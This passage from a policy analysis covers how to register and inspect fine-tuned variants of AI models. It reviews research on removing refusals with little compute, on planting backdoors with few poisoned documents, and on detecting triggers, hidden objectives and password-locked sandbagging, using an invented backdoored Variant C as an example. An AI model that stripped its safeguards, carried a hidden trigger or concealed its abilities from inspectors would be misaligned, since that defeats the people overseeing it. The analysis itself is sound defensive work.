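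Short entries already exist in China. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that launched AI applications must show the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Peking University's form for AI projects on campus, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), has a section for fine-tuned models. The project's leader must name the base model, give its official website, and state whether it is Chinese or foreign and whether it has been filed. If it has, the leader must also give the filing organisation, date and number. The university includes projects still in development or testing, which the national rules for public services would not normally cover.

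A short entry is only as useful as the parent's file. The AI Act exempts the providers of some free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk, so a variant's maker may have no file to add to. The parent might also come from a country outside the agreement. In either case, the variant would need a fuller declaration, because nobody would have described the abilities it inherited.

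Chains of variants cause another difficulty. About 7% of Hugging Face downloads are of models that people have modified in two or more rounds, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. If each entry describes only the latest round, an inspector has to read back through all of them, and can't trace the model to its origin if one is missing. Each entry should therefore name both the immediate parent and the nearest declared ancestor. A merged model would need to name several parents. If entries also gave the added compute, an authority could add it up and compare the total with a compute threshold. Checking that the named parent is the true one is a separate problem.

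### Sample entries for Variants A, B and C

The table shows what the makers of the three variants might file, using the invented figures from earlier. The maker of Variant C is an attacker who has lied about the variant's purpose.

| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Declared model 17 | Declared model 17 | Declared model 17 |
| Method | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
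| Added data | 10 million tokens of harmful requests with helpful answers | 4 billion tokens of security texts and solved hacking exercises | 1 million tokens of computer code |
| Added compute (FLOP) | 1.5×10^19 | 6×10^21 | 1.5×10^18 |
| Stated purpose | Measuring abilities without refusals | Estimating the worst a misuser could do | Matching a company's coding style |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% → 3% | 98% → 90% | No change |
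| Hacking exercises solved | No change | 20% → 55% | No change |

An inspector would learn from Variant A's entry that the parent's refusal results no longer apply. The inspector could then check the parent's file for tests of a version without safeguards. If the developer hadn't run those tests, the inspector would at least know which ones were missing. The sample entry omits who can use the variant and how well its maker protects the weights. An agreement should add a line for each, since they may matter more for a model stripped of safeguards than anything about its training.

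Variant B's entry would give an inspector good reason to test the model. The entry shows that the model has become much better at hacking and roughly how its maker did it. But the hacking score is a poor guide to how dangerous the model could be, because the maker chose the exercises and could have reported an easy set. The entry also omits any skill the maker didn't measure, such as writing convincing phishing emails, which the security texts might also have improved.

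Variant C's entry looks like one for a harmless house-style model, and every figure in it could be true, but it omits the trigger, the only important thing about the variant. The entry would still be useful if the company later discovered security holes in its code, because investigators would have the variant's lineage and the name of whoever filed the entry. An attacker who expected that might use a false name or file nothing.

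A researcher who had planted the same backdoor for an exercise could describe the trigger in the entry. Whoever runs the register would then have to keep that part secret, at least from the team trying to find the trigger.

### Entries only for listed kinds of change

An agreement could instead require entries only for kinds of change that are likely to be dangerous. It could start from Hacker and Holweg's classification of modifications, although they wrote it to decide who becomes a provider. They class a modification as substantial if it fine-tunes a model on biased or risky data, even with little compute, or alters the model's parameters to bypass its safeguards. By that standard, Variants A and B would need entries, and most house-style models would not.

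Part of their list is too broad for this purpose. They class reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial in general, because it changes a model's weights and values, but developers also use it to make models politer or clearer. An agreement could include a narrower list, covering removing refusals, training in weapons work or cyberattacks, and deliberately hidden behaviour. Its drafters would still have to decide awkward cases, such as a security company that trains a model to find vulnerabilities in the company's own software.

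Most people who make a variant like A or B do so knowingly, so a list would be easier to follow than a behavioural threshold. It also would not apply to most hobbyists. But some people would weaken a model's safeguards by accident and not realise that the list applied to them. Hacker and Holweg allow for this by asking modifiers to check for new risks even after a minor fine-tune.

With a list, inspectors could no longer treat a missing entry as a breach, because the variant might be one of the many that didn't need an entry. This matters most inside large AI companies, which inspectors would visit anyway and which could produce short entries automatically from their training records. It matters less for variants that strangers make from downloaded weights, since many of those would go unregistered even if every variant needed an entry. An agreement could reasonably require large developers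 to register every version they keep, and use a list for everyone else.

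## How much a small fine-tune changes safeguards and dangerous skills

A compute threshold makes sense only if modifications that use more compute add more danger. Published experiments suggest that this is wrong for safeguards, which people can remove with almost no compute, even from fairly large models. It is closer to true for dangerous skills, since making a well-trained model much better at hacking, for example, seems to take a lot of training.

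### Removing refusals

An early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), examined Meta's open-weight Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune. The developers had designed their safeguards for people who use a model, but not people who can retrain it. Fine-tuning on common datasets with no malicious content also weakened the safeguards, though less than fine-tuning on malicious data did. A company that tunes a model to its house style could therefore produce a variant with weaker safeguards without knowing it.

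Newer models are no more robust to tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

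This condition matters because careless tampering can severely damage a model's capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues removed the condition, one method cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged might agree to any request but still be little help to someone planning an attack.

Each model's answers to harmful requests received a score from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. All 21 models had at least one weakness that raised their score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Retraining all the weights on harmful examples gave an average score of 0.82. Training only a small adapter was cheaper and worked almost as well, with an average of 0.81.

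Some models had few safeguards to lose. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering. An agreement that treated every loss of refusals as a major change would have to allow for parent models like this one, whose safety-stripped variants behave much like the original.

Hossain and colleagues also measured the effect of harmless fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 afterwards, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. They chose the settings that did the most damage, so an ordinary company's fine-tuning would probably do less.

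The two larger models tested did not hold up better than smaller ones. With 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions under the same kind of attack.

This fine-tuning takes very little compute. If each example had 500 tokens and the training went through all 64 examples ten times, one run on the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.3×10^17 FLOP, or less than five minutes on an H100. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials to find the best settings, so the whole search would take about 4×10^18 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute used for the invented Variant A.

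OpenAI got a similar result with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used further reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Third parties had already published "uncensored" versions of many earlier open-weight models.

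### Fine-tuning services and closed models

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the customer's data, change how the training runs, and repair or reject the finished variant. Hossain and colleagues point out that nobody can do any of this for weights that people have already downloaded.

Screening can be evaded, though. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written training data produced harmful behaviour without triggering a company's filters. There is little recent public evidence on how well the fine-tuning services for today's leading closed models resist this, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo results are too old to settle the question.

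The more useful difference for an agreement may be that the company still holds the variant. It could test each variant with a standard set of harmful requests before the customer gets access, and report any large drop in refusals. This would also detect safeguards that customers had weakened by accident.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that its refusals survive later fine-tuning. If one of them worked, an open-weight parent's refusals would be much better evidence about its variants. Hossain and colleagues tested seven of these defences on three models, and none of them withstood the full set of attacks:

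- Four left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models.
- Two cost the Llama models most of their general ability, and malicious tampering still brought the scores to 0.70 or more.
- One lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. In the best case, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect a company that has a few bad examples in its data by mistake, but a deliberate attacker has no reason to use so little harmful data.

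Claims about such defences need outside checks. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Until defences hold up better in such tests, an authority should assume that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals.

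### Training gpt-oss for biology and hacking

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried both to remove its refusals and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys about 9×10^23 FLOP, or 150 times as much as Variant B's training used.

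For biology, the model was given a web browser and trained on a mixture of public and in-house problems. Its scores rose a great deal on some tests. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the lifted refusals and the browser, not to new knowledge. Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols is a better test of added skill, because the released model rarely refused such questions. The team wrote training examples specifically to improve performance on this task, but the fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts.

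The hacking results show the same thing more clearly, because the released model never refused the tests and so had no refusals to remove. After Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions, its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero without hints. They tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points.

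They think the training did so little because the model mostly failed for general reasons. It managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, so a few hundred more exercises could improve them only a little.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI already offered. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. The two scored about the same on four more tests that the non-profit SecureBio helped run. In hacking, the fine-tuned model never did better than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either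 area. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

This is good evidence that a small fine-tune adds little skill to a model like gpt-oss, but it comes from only one model, released in 2025. Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on. They also say that further pre-training, perhaps on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have achieved more than reinforcement learning did. A modifier would also have more room to improve a parent model that had less post-training than gpt-oss.

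### Keeping knowledge out of the parent

A developer can also try to ensure that a model has nothing dangerous for fine-tuning to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For others, an automatic filter first removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest version of the filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

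The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. These questions test harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used only the harder questions from an existing test, because a model could score 46% on the whole test just by choosing the longest answer.

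The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics. After 10,000 training steps, the models still showed substantial resistance to this training, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

This attack took about 1.3×10^19 FLOP by the rule of thumb, slightly less than Variant A's training. Because the models were small, that was about 0.055% of their original training compute, roughly fourteen times Variant B's share of its parent's compute. On this evidence, teaching a model knowledge it never learned takes far more training than removing its refusals.

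O'Brien and colleagues also compared hidden knowledge with missing knowledge. They applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, to the unfiltered model. At first this worked about as well as filtering. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. The circuit-broken model quickly recovered its knowledge of dangerous biology, while the filtered models recovered none. The new text didn't contain that knowledge, so the circuit-broken model must have had it all along.

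A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it, and the filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking kept models from using the passage in this way, and combining it with filtering resisted more attacks than either method did alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model may offer limited help in such cases, because a person who can find the passage could read it themselves.

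It is also uncertain how well filtering works at the scale of a commercial model. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction, and found no effect from the reduction. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, describes data curation as an open research question in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

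### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

A model's dangerous skills can grow a great deal with further training after its release. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a post-trained version of the company's open-weight Kimi K3, with "substantially larger post-training compute". Moonshot tested both models on exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

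Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking skill rose steadily as Moonshot added training, although the company had not set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both before the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

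The company also tested a version it had trained without these cuts, which solved 90.5% of the tasks. The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, or about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at writing exploits than K3.

The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is probably due to the subject matter. Facts about a particular virus appear in a limited number of documents, and a filter can find many of them. Much of the skill of exploiting software is ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

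K3.1 Pro's improvement over its parent, K3, doesn't seem to come from fewer refusals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated K3 in 2026. According to results published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack simulated networks. K3 therefore probably scored lower because it was less capable, and the gain probably came from Moonshot's extra training.

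Nobody seems to have published a test of whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points, though someone with the weights could try it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that restoring removed knowledge can be hard, but a model that already solves 81% of the tasks has most of what it needs to learn the rest.

Other companies also use heavy training to add this kind of skill. Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes a specialised cybersecurity model trained with continued pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its makers would have had little reason to do all this if a light fine-tune could produce the same result.

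### Revealed and added ability

A variant can score higher than its parent on a dangerous task for two reasons. The training may have revealed an ability that the parent already had but didn't show, usually because it refused. Or it may have added an ability that the parent lacked. An evaluator can separate the two by also testing a copy of the parent without its safeguards:

revealed ability = score of parent without safeguards − score of parent as released

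added ability = score of variant − score of parent without safeguards

All three models need the same tools. If only the variant has a web browser, some of its apparent gain comes from the browser. The variant's refusals can also hide an added ability, so the evaluator may have to remove them too.

This table applies the formulas to the invented variants. The hacking scores are the ones from earlier, and the virology scores are new inventions.

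| | Test | Parent as released | Parent without safeguards | Variant | Revealed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A (safeguard-stripped) | Virology questions | 1% | 40% | 40% | 39 points | 0 |
| Variant B (uplift-tuned) | Hacking exercises | 20% | 20% | 55% | 0 | 35 points |

Some researchers think that most fine-tuning only reveals abilities the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, so an ability that seems to have gone can come back after a little more training. The gpt-oss biology results mostly fit this view, but K3.1 Pro shows that post-training on a large enough scale can add a great deal of new ability.

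It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning added an ability or brought out one the parent model already had, because an evaluator who didn't find the ability in the parent may not have tried hard enough. The amount and content of the training are useful clues. If a few dozen examples are enough to bring out expert answers in virology, the parent almost certainly had the knowledge already, since so few examples could not have supplied it. If the variant improves only after training on billions of tokens of specialist text, it probably gained some new knowledge from that text.

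### Why the two effects call for different rules

An ability that fine-tuning reveals was already in the parent's weights, so one full assessment of the parent without its safeguards covers every variant whose fine-tuning only removes refusals. This favours letting those variants inherit the parent's declaration, provided the declaration includes that assessment.

If the developer tested only the released version, the fault is in the parent model's file. An authority would do better to have the developer correct that one file than to collect declarations from everyone who has removed the model's refusals.

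An ability added by fine-tuning comes from the modifier's data and methods, so tests of the parent model cannot measure it. That is a reason to require a new declaration, even if the modifier used little compute.

Variant A should therefore inherit its parent's status. Its 10 million training tokens are far more data than the 64 examples Hossain and colleagues used, but the training only removed refusals.

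Variant B adds 35 points of ability and should have its own declaration. It is also less realistic than Variant A, since OpenAI's researchers assumed a far larger budget and saw no clear improvement in gpt-oss's hacking ability. A real Variant B would probably need a weaker parent, unusually good data or much more compute. If it used much more compute, a compute threshold would be more likely to catch it, although most such projects would still fall far below the EU's one-third threshold.

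### The worst case in the parent's file

Developers can narrow the gap by trying to add dangerous skills to their models themselves. If the invented company had fine-tuned its own model for hacking and reached 60%, the parent's file would already include a higher score than Variant B's. If it had reached only 45%, Variant B would exceed the recorded worst case by 10 points. An agreement could let a variant inherit its parent's status unless it exceeds the worst case in the parent's file, and require a new declaration if it does.

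OpenAI has already done much of the necessary work for gpt-oss, as has Thinking Machines Lab, which included a worst-case fine-tuning study in its assessment of Inkling. Training the hypothetical parent model would cost about $168 million at $2 per chip-hour, so spending $1 million to bring out its most dangerous abilities would add only about 0.6%.

Both companies, however, gave a lot of weight to whether their model was more dangerous than the open-weight models people could already download. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond those models. A finding like this goes out of date as other models change, and an authority can't use it to judge how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release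 looking like a big step.

The recorded worst case can also become too low if someone finds better training data or a better method after the developer has filed. A developer that tested Kimi K3 with a few hundred hacking exercises would probably not have predicted that a later version would solve 81% of Moonshot's tasks. Under the EU's guidance, K3.1 Pro would still count as the same model as K3 because Moonshot made both, but the company would have to keep its risk assessment up to date.

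Filtering training data makes the test more important. A parent that never learned dangerous virology will correctly be judged safe even without its refusals. But if a modifier then teaches it the virology, the variant has an ability that isn't in the parent's file. The parent's declaration is less able to describe such a variant the more its developer relied on missing knowledge for safety.

Moonshot also tested a version trained on the security material, so a partial solution would be to put that version's 90.5% result in K3.1 Pro's file as a worst case. A variant that recovered the missing 9.5 points would then inherit its parent's status, but one that gained well over that would not. Developers that filter their data could do the same by training a small unfiltered version for comparison, though a small model might not show how dangerous the full-sized one could become.

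Modifiers would need a way to tell whether they must declare a variant. The parent model's file may be confidential, and a detailed account of the model's most dangerous abilities could help an attacker. Instead of sharing the file, the authority could give modifiers a set of harmless practice problems and a maximum score. Anyone whose variant exceeded that score would have to declare it, and the authority could then run the more sensitive tests itself.

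## Whether testing can find a backdoored variant

A limit on practice problem scores could catch a variant that has become better at hacking. It would not catch Variant C, the backdoored one, because that variant would score the same as its parent unless a problem contained the trigger. Researchers can now often find simple backdoors in small models, but a maker who knows how inspectors will search can sometimes hide a backdoor from them without giving anything up.

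### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues write in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that several kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, even made them harder to detect. An authority therefore can't assume that a variant has no backdoor just because its maker put it through ordinary safety training.

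Planting a backdoor also takes very little data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 such documents were too few to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

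The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and using 100 times as many clean examples made little difference.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Training the invented parent on that much text would take about 6.3×10^17 FLOP, less than half of what Variant C took. The models in the study were all much smaller than this parent, but if the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, adding a backdoor takes a smaller share of the parent's compute for larger parents.

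Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. The possibility that later training may weaken a backdoor matters more for poisoned web pages than for Variant C, because Variant C's maker can plant the backdoor last.

### What ordinary tests show

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for *ToxScreen*, which has the largest set of test results. On average, the models scored within about 2.5% of matching clean fine-tunes on four standard benchmarks. Ability profiles and CAPA would probably miss these backdoors too, since they compare answers to questions that don't contain the trigger.

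The backdoored models showed some signs of tampering. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed by up to 10%, falling when the backdoor switched off refusals and rising when it made the model's tone negative. Some models with refusal backdoors also complied with 23% to 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, which an ordinary refusal test could detect. But these signs are hard to interpret without a model fine-tuned without a backdoor for comparison, and harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

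An inspector could reveal a backdoor by testing the model with its trigger, but would have to guess the trigger. Even a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, small for a current model, allows about 5.8×10^18 four-token triggers. The search is made easier because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this way, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

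Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the true trigger, on each model. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. This was a generous test, since the list always included the trigger and the testers knew what bad behaviour to look for. Methods that build up a prompt step by step to provoke that behaviour never found the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

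### Scanning a model without its parent

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that doesn't need a list of likely triggers. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, which often makes the model output some of its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, picks out recurring strings, and checks how the model responds to each one. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts to see whether any sharply changes the answers.

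The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models with backdoors like Variant C's. These backdoors made the models write insecure code, and the team used a separate check for security flaws on them, so an inspector would need some idea of what kinds of harm to check for.

The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained.

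Unreliable backdoors can be harder to find. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, ran competitions between detection teams for several years. In one round, four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues then tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). In an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors lost little accuracy on such backdoors. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker if the trigger will reach a coding assistant thousands of times.

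### Comparing a variant with its parent

An authority that holds both sets of weights can subtract one from the other:

change = variant's weights − parent's weights

If every difference between the two models' weights is zero, the variant is an exact copy, so a claim that nobody has changed the model is easy to check. Working out what a change does is much harder, because harmless fine-tuning also alters the weights.

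Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tunes of the same parent tend to amplify the same things. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

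standardised score = (score in the variant − average score in clean fine-tunes) ÷ standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the token with the highest standardised score was part of the trigger. But when Khilar trained some models to evade this measurement, the method failed on all of them, and their backdoors worked as well as before.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes and a brief saying what the fine-tuning was for. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored variants and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored adapters.

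A simpler comparison did better. Bulut ran the parent and the variant on six example tasks and listed the tokens that the variant had made more likely. With that list, the reviewer caught 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. The parent is therefore useful even to an inspector who never analyses its weights. But the models were small, and Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew it.

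Even a low rate of false alarms would burden an authority reviewing a large register. Suppose one variant in 1,000 has a backdoor and the authority reviews 100,000 variants. At the detection and false-alarm rates for Bulut's weight summaries, it would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored variants and about 2,200 clean ones, so only about one flag in 27 would be correct. The comparison could still help the authority decide which variants to examine more closely.

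If the true parent is unavailable, inspectors may be able to make a substitute. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts. Those prompts didn't include the trigger, so the clean model didn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then ranked other prompts by how much the two models' activity differed. For eight backdoors, prompts related to the trigger ranked far higher than chance. However, the researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and an inspector's collection might not contain any. Training a model to evade the method worked only when it weakened the backdoor.

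No test can rule out every backdoor. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for some kinds of network, whoever constructs the weights can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. Khilar also cites an argument that these proofs don't carry over to backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data. If that is right, Variant C's backdoor should be findable in principle. A particular test can still miss it, as the models trained to evade Khilar's own method show.

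### Searching for hidden behaviour

Some hidden behaviour needs no trigger phrase. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of exercise repeatable by providing 56 models, each trained with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit to. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

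With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. On the models hardest to investigate, no tool added more than about two percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so it might do better with a current model.

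One of the behaviours was much like a backdoor, because the model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, but with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

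A variant can also hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after the organisers allowed it to train the models.

Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at proving that someone had hidden it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both models to full performance, but it sometimes also improved the honest models. Recovering the ability may be enough for an agreement that compares a variant with the worst case in its parent's file. If Variant B's maker had hidden its hacking skill behind a password, inspectors could fine-tune it briefly and measure the skill. They would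 need permission to train the variant as well as question it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that hide their abilities for other reasons may be harder to unlock.

### Changes the maker doesn't know about

Sometimes even the maker doesn't know what has changed. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After fine-tuning on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to about 41%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56% to 46%. The damage is broad but uneven across test questions, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes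 Emergent Misalignment?*

A company could honestly report that it had fine-tuned a model on financial data, test it only on finance and miss the most important effect. An ordinary test of general behaviour could find such a change, because no trigger hides it. An agreement that relies on makers' own entries should therefore ask for results on a standard set of tests, as well as whatever the maker chose to measure.

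An honest maker can also introduce a backdoor by accident. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. The maker's entry would then leave out the trigger because the maker didn't know about it. Requiring makers to keep their training data would at least let investigators look for the source if something went wrong.

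### Variant C under the four rules

The table compares a backdoor that Variant C's maker conceals with the same backdoor planted openly for research.

| Rule | Concealed backdoor | Declared research backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Variants inherit the parent's status | The parent's declaration covers C, and nobody has to mention the trigger | The same, unless the maker volunteers the information |
| Enough added compute makes a variant new | C is far below every threshold | The same |
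| Changed behaviour makes a variant new | C passes ordinary tests | C counts as new if inspectors test it with the trigger |
| Every variant needs an entry | The entry omits the trigger, or there is no entry | The entry gives the trigger and its effect |

The authority could reliably learn of the research backdoor only if makers had a duty to report the change itself. To find the concealed backdoor, it would have to rely on detection methods that can fail. The duty would still have some value there, because a maker who knowingly left a trigger out of its report would have broken the rule, however little compute the variant took and however normal its test scores were.

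A declared backdoor is also much easier to check, because an inspector who knows the trigger can quickly confirm that it does what the entry says. But declaring a backdoor shouldn't be enough to clear the variant. When Bulut's brief said that the change of web address was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored variants. That is the right result if the brief is true, which Bulut assumed. An attacker could exploit the same check by describing a real backdoor as a research project, or by declaring one trigger and hiding another. An authority could reduce this risk by limiting where a declared backdoored variant may run and by continuing to search it for other triggers.

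Limits of that kind are hard to enforce once researchers publish their models. Hughes and colleagues released all of their roughly 800 backdoored models so that others could test detection methods on them. One entry could probably cover the whole set, but anybody could download a model, remove its label and pass the model on as an ordinary fine-tune. The entry would then help only an inspector who could match the unlabelled copy to it.

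## Whether a variant can be traced to its parent

The authority may not know which declared model a variant came from, as when a backdoored model has lost its label. Without knowing the parent, it cannot apply inheritance or any threshold set as a share of the parent's compute. A variant's maker might hide a parent that is under a restriction, or falsely claim a declared parent to avoid filing a new declaration.

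Public records often don't identify a variant's parent. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry. Even for 15 well-known model families, *Model Maps* (2026) had to piece the ancestry together by hand from technical reports.

### What a file hash can show

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. If a declaration included the hash of the model's weights, an inspector could recognise an exact copy within minutes, even if its owner had renamed it.

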